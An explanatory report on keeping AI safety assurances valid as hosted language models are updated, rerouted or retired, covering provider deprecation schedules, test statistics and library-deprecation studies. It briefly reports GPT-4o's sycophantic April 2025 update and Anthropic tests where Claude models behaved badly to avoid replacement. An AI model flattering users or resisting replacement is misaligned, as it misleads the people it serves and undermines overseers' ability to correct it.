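# Keeping AI safety assurances valid when models are updated or retired

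## What a safety assurance is tied to

A safety assurance is a justified claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, together with the evidence for it. When the system runs on a large language model, most of that evidence comes from tests of one version of the model. Model suppliers replace versions on their own schedule, often within months, and the people who rely on the assurance have little say. After a replacement, those people need to decide, by a stated procedure, whether the assurance holds for the changed system. This decision, called re-certification, depends on exactly what the original evidence was about.

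### Hosted models and their names

Many applications use a language model by sending text over the internet to a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which runs the model on its own computers and sends back an answer. A model used this way is called a hosted model, and programs reach it through an application programming interface (API). Each request includes a short string that names the model. OpenAI's catalogue, *Models*, lists dozens of models, including chat models, speech models and `omni-moderation`, which identifies potentially harmful text and images.

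A model name can identify a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model whose name the provider intends never to reassign, or it can be an alias, which the provider can point at a newer snapshot. For example, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a dated snapshot of an Anthropic model, while `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent snapshot of that version. Anthropic recommends the dated form for applications in real use. However, a name's form doesn't reliably show which type it is. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company dropped dates from its names starting with the 4.6 generation, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot even though it looks like the older alias. Google offers aliases such as `gemini-flash-latest`, which moves with every new release, and "stable" names, for which it promises only that the underlying models "usually don't change".

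Even a true snapshot fixes only part of what a user encounters. The served system includes everything that shapes an answer, such as the model's weights (the numbers set during training), the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text), filters, routing, tools and hosting settings. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the parts other than the weights differ between companies that host the same model. By default, Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI models with a content filter that OpenAI's own API does not apply. Together AI serves the open model `gpt-oss-120b` in a disclosed compressed number format, while Groq serves the same weights at an undisclosed precision. Customers who request the same model by name can therefore get different behaviour from different hosts.

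### Four kinds of assurance

The most familiar kind of assurance is an evaluation result. Testers ask a model a set of questions, score the answers and report how many were harmful. An automated grader, which is a second model, often does the scoring. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, stresses that the harm rate depends on the model and also on how the testers tried to elicit harm, which threats they had in mind, how they sampled the questions and what they counted as harmful.

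Anyone who relies on an evaluation result assumes that the tested model is the one now in use. This is a reasonable assumption about the model's weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a developer trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and then deploys it. The deployed model doesn't learn from its users, so the evaluation stays valid for those weights until the next update. However, a provider can change a filter or a system prompt without changing the weights. Outsiders would need a chain of custody, a checkable link from the published evaluation to the system now being served. Abraham and Bucknall looked for one at nine providers and found no complete example.

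A fine-tune is a model made by training a provider's base model further on one's own data. A company might fine-tune a model to refer certain questions to a human, then test that it does so reliably. The company's confidence depends on the base model in two ways. First, the fine-tune runs only while the provider keeps the base model available; OpenAI's *Deprecations* ties the end of access to fine-tuned models to the deprecation of their base. Second, a company that plans to repeat the training on a newer base is assuming that the same data will produce the same behaviour.

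An assurance that relies on a monitor usually depends on two models, the one being monitored and the monitor itself. A monitor watches a model's inputs, outputs or internal states and flags or blocks some of them. Its developers typically set its alarm threshold using examples from one model and assume that later traffic will resemble them. A monitor that reads internal states is tied even more closely to that model, because a direction in one model's internal states need not mean anything in another's. Many monitors are also hosted models that a provider can withdraw, as OpenAI did with its `text-moderation` filters in October 2025.

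Finally, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. It relies on test results, fine-tunes and monitors, and therefore on the assumptions behind each. It also assumes that all the evidence describes the same system. Suppose a team tested its model in March, switched to a different snapshot, and then set its monitor's threshold in June. Both pieces of evidence may be sound, but neither shows how that monitor performs on the model tested in March.

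### Four ways the model can change

The simplest event is retirement, the date on which a model stops being available. It normally follows a deprecation, when the provider announces that it will withdraw the model later. A request to a retired model typically returns an error, as Google notes in its documentation, so the failure is visible and no user receives an answer from an untested model. However, the application's owner now needs a replacement, usually quickly, and has no evidence of their own about how it behaves in their application.

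An alias that moves to a new snapshot produces no error. Google switched `gemini-flash-latest` to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash that May. Applications that used this name kept running without code changes, but on a different model each time. If the newer model does worse at something the older one did acceptably (a regression), customers may be the first to notice.

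Developers who avoid aliases can still get a different model through rerouting, in which the provider answers requests for a withdrawn model with another model instead of an error. On 8 October 2026 Google deprecated `gemini-3.7-flash`, which had been generally available for eight weeks, and began routing requests for it to `gemini-3.8-flash`. A developer who had followed Google's advice to name a specific stable model was then in much the same position as one who had used an alias.

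The last event is a change to the system around a model while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic states that the weights behind each of its model names stay fixed, but that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the procedure that picks each word from the model's list of likely ones) can change. It says these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Only the user can judge how minor the differences are for a given use. For example, a slightly stricter filter could matter a great deal to a service that discusses drug doses.

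A silent update is a change in the behaviour of a served system that is not publicly tied to a named version and date. Some of the events above can also be silent updates, depending on what the provider discloses. Adjusting a safety classifier without disclosing it is a silent update, even if the weights are untouched. An alias move is not one if the provider announces it with the new version and the date.

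### An invented example: the pharmacy assistant

Suppose a pharmacy chain lets customers type questions about medicines into an app. A triage model, fine-tuned on the chain's past enquiries, reads each question first. It sends anything urgent to a human pharmacist and passes the rest to an assistant, which is a hosted model snapshot with a system prompt written by the chain. A hosted content filter then checks every answer before the customer sees it.

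Before launch, the chain's staff wrote 300 test questions of the kind they expected the assistant to handle and ran them through the whole system. An automated grader, also a hosted model, marked all 300 answers as harmless. Based on this result, the chain wrote a short safety case whose central claim is that at most 1% of the assistant's answers are harmful.

That claim depends on four hosted models: the triage model, the assistant, the filter and the grader. Any of them can change without the others. Replacing the assistant's snapshot changes the answers, and replacing the triage model changes which questions reach the assistant. The grader is easy to overlook because customers never deal with it, but the chain needs it to repeat its original test in the same way.

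### The rule of three

A test with no harmful answers can support a claim of "at most 1%" because of a result from medical statistics known as the rule of three. If an event did not occur in any of *n* independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. With 300 questions, that is 3/300, or 1%.

The derivation is short. Let *p* be the true probability that an answer is harmful. The probability that one answer is harmless is 1 − *p*, and the probability that *n* independent answers are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

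(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For *n* = 300 the exact answer is 0.99%, and Kaur gives 299 as the smallest number of clean trials that supports a 1% limit. If 1% of the assistant's answers were harmful, a clean run of 300 would happen a little less than one time in twenty.

The pharmacy's claim would therefore have lost its support if the grader had marked even one answer as harmful. The upper limit would have risen to about 1.6%, and the chain would have needed about 473 questions in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%.

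Doctors adopted the rule as a warning against reading too much into a clean record. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations that had reported no major blood vessel injuries leading to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the results were compatible with a true risk of up to 4 in 1,000 or up to 12 in 100.

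A 1% limit can also allow many failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) translates test results into incidents by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate, which gives the expected number of failures. If the pharmacy's customers ask 10,000 questions a week, a 1% limit allows an average of 100 harmful answers a week. Lower limits require many more tests. By Kaur's figures, a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 clean answers and 0.01% requires 29,956.

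The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent, but test questions often are not. Suppose the staff chose 30 medicines and wrote ten questions about each. A model that handles one question about warfarin well will probably handle the next one well, so the second question adds less information than the first. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions in each cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between answers within a cluster. With *m* = 10 and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 300 questions then provide about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 1.9%.

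A safety assurance also depends on the grader, because *zero harmful answers* means that the grader found none. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were for any such result. If the pharmacy's grader recognises half of all harmful answers, the test's 1% limit applies only to recognised harmful answers, and the limit for all harmful answers is 2%.

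More fundamentally, the limit applies only to the kind of question the testers sampled. If the staff wrote no questions about infants, but 5% of customers' questions concern them and the assistant gets every one of those wrong, the test would still come back clean despite a true harm rate of at least 5%. Kaur notes more generally that, without some assumption linking test questions to real ones, a clean test places no upper limit on harm in use. Kaur also found some evidence of a gap between test questions and real ones. In a comparison of two widely used sets of adversarial test prompts with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Part of that difference is by design, since such prompts imitate attackers and the queries came from ordinary use. For the pharmacy, the obvious remedy would be to draw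 its test questions at random from those customers actually ask.

The same restriction applies to the system. All 300 trials tested one combination of triage model, snapshot, system prompt and filter. If the provider moves the assistant to a new snapshot, the new combination has had no trials, so the rule of three gives no limit for it. The old result may still be informative if the two snapshots behave alike, but the 300 clean answers cannot show that they do.

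## How providers retire, redirect and change models

The pharmacy chain can rely on its 300 clean answers only while its providers keep serving the models it tested. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish retirement schedules, which differ in how much notice customers get and in what happens to requests for a model after it is retired.

### Notice periods

OpenAI promises the longest notice of the three. It gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model (one released for ordinary production use) and at least three months for specialised variants, such as those tuned for chat or coding. It can retire preview models on much shorter notice, and gives two weeks as an example. It can retire any model sooner if safety or compliance concerns require it. In some cases, customers can keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity.

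Customers build on previews despite the short notice. In *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a post on Google's developer forum, one company described using that preview as a "strict decision-making criterion" in a live system, where even minor changes in output posed a serious risk. Google withdrew the same preview from the Gemini API, its interface for individual developers, 18 days after announcing its end.

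Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Its *Model deprecations* also gives each active model a date before which the company does not expect to retire it, such as "Not sooner than September 22, 2027" for Claude Opus 5.5. Once that date passes, customers can count on only the 60 days' notice. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, was still active in early December 2026, but its date had been 15 October. Anthropic's six retirement announcements from December 2025 to November 2026 gave 60 to 62 days' notice, whereas those for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, in the first half of 2025, gave about six months.

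Google sells its models through the Gemini API and through an enterprise platform on Google Cloud, and its commitments differ between the two. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* page gives that model a retirement date of "July 21, 2027 or later", a year after its release. For Gemini 3.7 Flash on the Gemini API, Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that tracks changes to Google's documentation, recorded "no shutdown date announced" when the model came out in August. The rerouting in October showed that this listing gave users very little assurance.

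Published shutdown dates can also change, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's did several times. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed its shutdown as no earlier than June 2026. By March, Google had set the shutdown on its cloud platform for 17 June, and in April it moved that date to 16 October. In August, the Gemini API's documentation dropped the shutdown date, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* log. On 18 September, Google announced that the 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay available "until further notice".

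That notice came 45 days later. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, shows that Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on 2 November and began rerouting requests for them on 1 December. A team that had put off re-testing when the October date disappeared would have had 29 days to do it.

### Retirements in late 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI set 23 October as the shutdown date for about a dozen older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, the first snapshot of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. For seven of them it recommended the same substitute, `gpt-5.6-sol`. The seven range from a 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 to o3-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. Customers who follow the recommendation will therefore be switching from very different models, and one customer's experience of the switch may be of little use to another.

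A second group of six models, including the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 and the reasoning model o3, is due to shut down on 11 December. OpenAI recommends replacing two of the six with `gpt-5.6-sol` at a particular reasoning setting, so changing only the model name in the request would not be enough.

The replacement may not last long either. When OpenAI shut down `chatgpt-4o-latest` on 17 February 2026, it recommended `gpt-5.1-chat-latest`. OpenAI announced that model's retirement 64 days later and shut it down on 23 July. A team that switched to the recommended model and re-tested its application in February would have had to start testing another replacement in April.

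On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on 30 November, 14 months after the date in the snapshot's name. On 23 November it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, so customers have to choose, test and install a replacement over the year-end holidays. In both cases, Anthropic retires the undated alias along with the snapshot.

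| Model | Announced | Last day or switch | Notice | Requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, o1 and others | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 days | No access |
| GPT-5 (August 2025), o3 and others | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 (due) | 183 days | No access |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days | Error |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 (due) | 60 days | Error |
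| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days | Gemini 3.8 Flash answers |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 (due) | 14 days | Gemini 4 Carbon answers |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | None in the release notes | Gemini 3.8 Flash answers |

Anyone who may later need to establish which model was available on a given day should keep dated copies of these announcements, because providers' records contain gaps and revisions. OpenAI's list shows `gpt-4-1106-preview` both as shut down on 26 March 2026 and as due to shut down on 23 October. Anthropic revises its recommended replacements after retiring a model. Its entry for Claude Sonnet 3.5, retired in October 2025, now recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did not exist at the time. Tech Dev Notes also recorded that Google's documentation gave no shutdown date for one Gemini preview model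 until 1 October 2026, when it listed a date two months earlier, 28 July.

### Rerouting on the Gemini API

In December 2025, Google's documentation described a model after shutdown as "completely turned off". The company has since moved towards rerouting requests to newer models. In March 2026 it shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 11 days after announcing the shutdown, and pointed the old name at Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

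Google also rerouted generally available models on 8 October, sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash and the 56-day-old Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. It had offered Gemini 3.7 Flash at an introductory price until 31 December, twelve weeks after the rerouting. A careful customer could have taken that date to mean the model would remain available at least until the new year.

Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026 as its most capable model, released Gemini 4 Carbon four weeks later, and deprecated Argon on 1 December. From 15 December, Google will route all Argon requests to Carbon, according to the notice reproduced by Releasebot. Google assures developers there that "existing integrations keep working", because the two models accept requests in the same format.

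According to the same notice, Carbon can use more thinking tokens on complex tasks. Thinking tokens are pieces of text that a model generates to work through a problem before it writes its answer. Google advises developers to review their time limits and their caps on output length before the switch. The cap on the Gemini API covers thinking and visible text together, so longer thinking leaves less room for the answer. In the pharmacy's app, an answer that used to end with a warning about a drug interaction could stop before the warning, even if the new model's knowledge of medicines is just as good.

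Rerouting the 2.5 models is a larger change. Requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Google's more capable Pro line, now go to a model from the faster, cheaper Flash line. Google lists several differences in what the new model accepts, including a different way of controlling how much reasoning it does. Some old requests may therefore still fail, and others may succeed with settings that the developers did not choose.

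### What an error does that rerouting does not

Customers notice almost immediately, without needing a test suite, when a model starts returning errors. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, a thread on Google's forum, developers reported that the model was returning a "not found" error (code 404) before its published shutdown date. One wrote that their application was "completely offline", and another reported a "massive production outage". The model came back while they were still posting.

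If the pharmacy's assistant stopped in this way, the app could tell customers to phone a pharmacist. They would wait longer, but nobody would receive advice from an untested model. Whether this happens depends on how the chain's programmers handled errors, because the app might itself reroute requests to a second model whenever the first one fails. A worse design would treat a missing verdict from the content filter as approval. If the filter's model disappeared, answers would then reach customers unchecked while the app seemed to work normally.

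Rerouting keeps the service running, which is better for many applications. A tool that drafts product descriptions is more useful with a slightly different model than with none. But if the pharmacy chain didn't notice a switch for four weeks, it would give out 40,000 answers from an untested combination, so it would probably prefer an error. This is a good argument for letting customers choose between rerouting and an error.

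Providers sometimes restrict a model to existing customers before retiring it. c-endo reported in *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"* that a newly created project received this error while Google's documentation still listed the model as available until October. A reply on the forum explained that Google was limiting the 2.5 models to previous users to preserve capacity. Google Cloud blocks new access to a stable model one month before its retirement date. An outside auditor, or a test team with a new account, may therefore be unable to compare the old model with its replacement in the weeks when doing so would be most useful for re-certification.

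### Cloud hosts, platforms and resellers

Many customers get a model through a cloud host, a data platform or a finished product, whose provider can set its own retirement schedule, rather than directly from the developer. Anthropic's retirement dates, for example, don't apply to Amazon Bedrock or to the version of Claude that Google manages on its cloud. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 19 February 2026, but Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026* (2026) scheduled the model's retirement from Snowflake's data platform for 28 April.

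Intermediaries can also drop a model before its provider does. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) set 31 July as the last day for both models in its Copilot coding assistant, four months before Google began rerouting Gemini 2.5 Pro. GitHub suggested Gemini 3.1 Pro as the alternative, but Google later sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Google's two services have given conflicting information about the same model names. On 16 November 2026, more than five weeks after the Gemini API began rerouting requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed both as supported models for a new discounted service. A developer who tested an application on one service and ran it on the other could have been using two different models under one name. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite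 retirement date*, a customer asked about a similar conflict, having found no shutdown date for that model on the Gemini API but a date of 20 October 2026 on Google Cloud.

Data residency requirements can further narrow the choice of replacement. The developer of a family wellness app wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* that the app's data had to stay in Canada, but the recommended successors seemed to run only in the United States, in the European Union or on a global service. Google Cloud made Gemini 3.8 Flash available in Canada on 9 November. The developer had been told to expect the old model's status to change in October, so there may have been little time to test the new one.

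Open models, whose weights anyone can download, give customers more control. In July 2026 Google Cloud gave three months' notice that it would retire 16 open-model services, including one for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A customer could move the same weights to another host, or run them on its own machines, and keep any safety evidence that concerns only the weights. Hosts can also alter an open model without retiring it. Databricks' *Generative AI models maintenance policy* lets the company make incremental updates to a model without changing its web address, although the model identifier included in each response changes to show the date of the update.

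Some platforms switch customers to a new model themselves. Retell AI (2026), which provides automated telephone agents, told customers that it would move agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash on 25 May 2026. Google kept serving the older model for another six months and then rerouted requests for it to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Two businesses that had tested the same model could therefore have been moved to different successors, six months apart, depending only on where they bought access. APIYI, which resells access to many companies' models, reroutes Gemini 3 Pro Preview as Google does, saying that customers still use the old name in live systems.

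### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

Retirements and reroutings at least leave a public record. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without renaming it. The company's fullest account of the change is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which it published that May. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

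OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy to check their impression. It released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

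The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because people often like being agreed with. The same bias had probably entered through training, where OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that its changes together had weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. The model's name did not change either, so it gave people who had evaluated GPT-4o in ChatGPT a month earlier no sign that they should test it again. Repeating the evaluation would have helped only if it included questions that bring out sycophancy, and OpenAI's own evaluation did not include any.

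### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

A model's answers can get worse even if nobody has changed its weights. In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company found these complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and investigated only when they became more frequent towards the end of the month. It found three faults in the systems that run the models. Anthropic also stated that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

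The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses more often than it should have. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public incident report, marks the problem as resolved on 17 September, about six weeks after the first complaints.

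Anthropic wrote in its postmortem that its evaluations had missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. An outside tester would also have struggled. In that worst hour, the routing fault would have affected about 48 questions in a 300-question test with requests spread evenly across servers. A fault in 1% of requests would have affected only about three questions, and the model might still have answered those acceptably.

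The fault also affected users unevenly. Anthropic's system tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server, so some people encountered the fault repeatedly while others never saw it. A tester on an unaffected server could have run all 300 questions and found nothing wrong. For this kind of change, a single re-test from one account is weak evidence that the service is unchanged for everyone.

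### Why providers retire models

OpenAI says it generally retires older models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones. For particular groups of models, it has also cited declining use, reliability and the wish to make it easier for developers to choose. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new releases. In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (2025), it explained that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in line with the number of models it serves. Google also cited capacity when it closed the 2.5 models to new users.

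These reasons have different implications for someone who holds a safety assurance. If a provider has found a serious flaw in a model, withdrawing it quickly protects users, and OpenAI's exception for safety concerns allows this. Limited capacity is a reason to stop offering an old model widely, but it is less of an obstacle to limited access for people who need to repeat a test. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies, and it lists risks to safety and to the models' welfare among the other drawbacks of retirement. The safety concern comes partly from Anthropic's own tests, in which some Claude models behaved badly in fictional scenarios to avoid being replaced.

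Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and it hopes one day to make past models available again. With the weights, it could rerun an old evaluation or investigate an incident discovered after a model's retirement. Its customers can do this only if Anthropic gives them access. The promise covers only the weights, whereas the faults of 2025 arose in other parts of the served system.

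## How software reacts when a component it depends on is withdrawn

A retirement notice helps users only if somebody acts on it. Software engineers have long studied a similar problem with libraries, which are packages of code that other programs use. When a library's developers change or remove something, the maintainers of those programs have to adapt. Much of this code is public, along with its full history of changes, so researchers can count how many maintainers adapt and measure how long they take.

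### Deprecation in ordinary libraries

Library developers usually deprecate a feature before removing it. The feature still works, but programmers who use it see a warning that often names a replacement. *How Do Developers React to API Deprecation?* (Robbes, Lungu and Röthlisberger, 2012) studied how users of Squeak and Pharo, two versions of the Smalltalk programming language, responded to deprecation. The data covered seven years and more than 2,600 projects, in which developers had deprecated 577 methods (operations that other code can call) and 186 classes (the larger units that contain methods).

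Only 14% of the deprecated methods led to changes in another project. For the median deprecation among these, 20% of the affected projects responded, or 40% after the researchers removed projects that were dead or barely active. The first response came within two weeks in half of the cases, but took 84 days or more in a quarter of them. The warnings partly explain the weak response. In nearly half of the cases, the advice was missing or unclear, or developers chose not to follow it.

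Smalltalk has a small community, so *On the reaction to deprecation* (Sawant, Robbes and Bacchelli, 2017) repeated the study with 25,357 projects that used at least one of five popular Java libraries. For four of the five, most projects had never changed the version they used, and the share that had updated ranged from 8% for Guice to 74% for Spring. Among projects that moved to a newer version that deprecated methods they were using, only 16% to 22%, depending on the library, dealt with every deprecated call.

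In *Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?*, Kula, German and colleagues (2017) studied 4,659 Java projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. For each of 2,736 superseded library versions, they compared the current number of users with the peak number. On average, the current number was 81.5% of the peak. This figure is an average over library versions, although the abstract presents it as the share of systems with outdated libraries.

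Security warnings did not reliably prompt updates either. Kula and colleagues contacted developers whose projects still used a library version with a known vulnerability, and 69% of the 16 who answered said they had not known about the vulnerability. With so few answers, the percentage is very uncertain.

Keeping an old version of a library is often reasonable. The library still behaves as it did when the programmers tested their program, so their test results stay valid. However, known security flaws remain, and updating later becomes harder.

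### Changes that keep the interface but alter behaviour

Many library developers use semantic versioning, a convention for numbering releases that is meant to show whether an update is safe. In version 2.4.1, for example, 2 is the major number, 4 the minor number and 1 the patch number. Developers raise the major number when they make a breaking change, one that can cause existing programs to fail. If they raise only the minor or patch number, existing programs should keep working.

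*Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021) examined 119,879 upgrades of Java libraries and found that 83.4% followed semantic versioning, the convention that only major releases may break existing code. However, 20.1% of the non-major releases, which were supposed to be safe, contained a breaking change. This share fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018 as developers became more careful. Only 7.9% of the 293,817 programs in the study were affected, mostly because programs rarely used the parts that had changed.

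These fairly reassuring numbers cover only changes to a library's interface, such as removing a method or changing what information it requires. A tool can find such changes by comparing the compiled code of two versions. Behavioural breaking changes, where the old call still works but gives a different result, are much harder to detect. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 97 studies and found that existing tools are accurate for interface changes but have limited coverage of behavioural ones. Programmers also often rely on behaviour that a library's developers never intended to guarantee, so the developers may not realise that a change will cause trouble.

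*Understanding the Impact of APIs Behavioral Breaking Changes on Client Applications* (Jayasuriya, Terragni and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from jsoup, a library for processing web pages. Version 1.8.1 began writing some HTML tags without a closing slash, so an image tag ended in `>` instead of ` />`. Programs that used jsoup still ran, but any that expected the exact old text would now get different text.

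Jayasuriya and colleagues measured how common such changes are in 8,086 Java projects whose tests all passed. They updated one library at a time to its latest stable version and reran each project's tests. Behavioural changes caused failures in 704 of 30,548 updates, or 2.3%. About two thirds of the failures came from minor or patch releases, though major updates were more likely to cause a failure than patch updates (3.5% compared with 1.6%).

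The true rate is probably higher than 2.3%, because a project's tests cover only some of the library functions it uses. The researchers also excluded 43% of the projects they first considered because those projects had no tests. The owners of those projects would have had no automatic way to notice a behavioural change.

### Why a hosted model is a harsher case

Programmers who distrust a new library version can keep the old one for years, as most in the Java studies did. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, points out that customers of a hosted model cannot do this, because every request fails once the provider shuts the model down. They have to switch to another model, even if they have not had time to test the replacement.

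Breaking changes are also harder to define for a hosted model than for a library. A library's documentation might state that a method returns a list in alphabetical order, and anyone can check whether a new version still does so. Model providers document the format of requests and answers, but no specification defines how a model should answer a question about warfarin. Two models can accept identical requests and give different advice, and people may reasonably disagree about which advice is better.

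The methods for finding behavioural changes in libraries also transfer poorly to language models. About 59% of the failing tests that Jayasuriya and colleagues analysed failed because the program hit an error, which is easy to detect. The rest failed only because someone had specified the correct result in advance. A language model that gives worse medical advice doesn't cause a program error, so nearly all the regressions that matter for safety would be of the kind that is harder to detect.

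The researchers also reran failing test suites ten times to exclude intermittent failures, which are usually unrelated to the library. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the same filter could discard as noise a harmful answer that a new model gives one time in twenty.

### Most migrations came after the shutdown

Kim made the first large measurement of what developers do when a hosted model is retired. Kim searched GitHub for commits, which are saved changes to a project's code, and collected 22,555 of them from 17,703 projects between 2024 and September 2026. Of these, 5,139 matched retirements that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had announced, including 3,933 that concerned models or services that had already shut down.

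Developers made 72% of these 3,933 commits after the shutdown date. But when two people independently read a sample of 300 matched commits, they agreed that only 62% were real migrations away from a retired model. Many of the others only updated a list of models or documentation. False matches were more common before shutdown than after it, so correcting for them raised the estimated share of migrations made after shutdown to 82% (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%).

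Many developers were very late. The median commit came 39 days after shutdown, and only 55% of the late ones came within three months. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. After the correction, and excluding projects that mainly list models or route between them, the late share was 82% both for projects with no GitHub stars and for those with at least 100.

A late migration does not always mean that an application had stopped working. The study's abstract describes the 82% as migrations made after the application had started failing, but the study's evidence only partly supports this. Among the genuine late migrations in the sample, the two readers classified 40% as repairs to a live system, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% as tidying of model lists. If these proportions hold for all late migrations, about a third of all migrations were late repairs.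 The figure could be higher, because programmers don't always describe the problem they are fixing, and some of the other applications may not have been in use at the time.

The study also covers only public code, and only migrations whose commit messages name the retired model. It leaves out projects that never replaced the model, which makes developers look more prompt than they were. But companies with private code may have staff assigned to track retirements. A hospital's software supplier could well be more prompt than the average GitHub project, though the study has no data to check this.

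### Whether longer notice helps

The share of late migrations differed widely between retirements. The table gives a selection of Kim's results, without the correction for false matches.

| Model or service | Provider | Notice in days | Commits | Made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Anthropic | 62 | 750 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | 62 | 308 | 97% |
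| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 114 | 53 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | OpenAI | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | OpenAI | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | OpenAI | 234 | 105 | 71% |
| Assistants API | OpenAI | 365 | 217 | 13–14% |

Kim estimated the effect of notice with a logistic regression, a standard method for modelling a yes-or-no outcome. Here the outcome is whether a migration was late. The model works with odds, the number of late migrations for each one made on time:

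ln(odds of being late) = *a* − 1.36 × ln(days of notice)

The constant *a* sets the overall level. In this equation, doubling the notice multiplies the odds of a late migration by 2^(−1.36), or about 0.39. Suppose that 89% of migrations are late with 60 days' notice, which is the corrected figure for Anthropic's models as a group and gives odds of about 8 to 1. Tripling the notice to 180 days would lower the odds to about 1.8 to 1, so about 64% of migrations would still be late. With a year's notice, about 41% would be late.

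The actual share for the Assistants API was far lower than 41%, so something besides the length of notice probably affected it. The Assistants API was a service for building chat assistants, not a model. Moving away from it meant rewriting part of an application, whereas replacing a model can be as simple as changing a name. As Kim acknowledges, the extra work may have encouraged people to plan.

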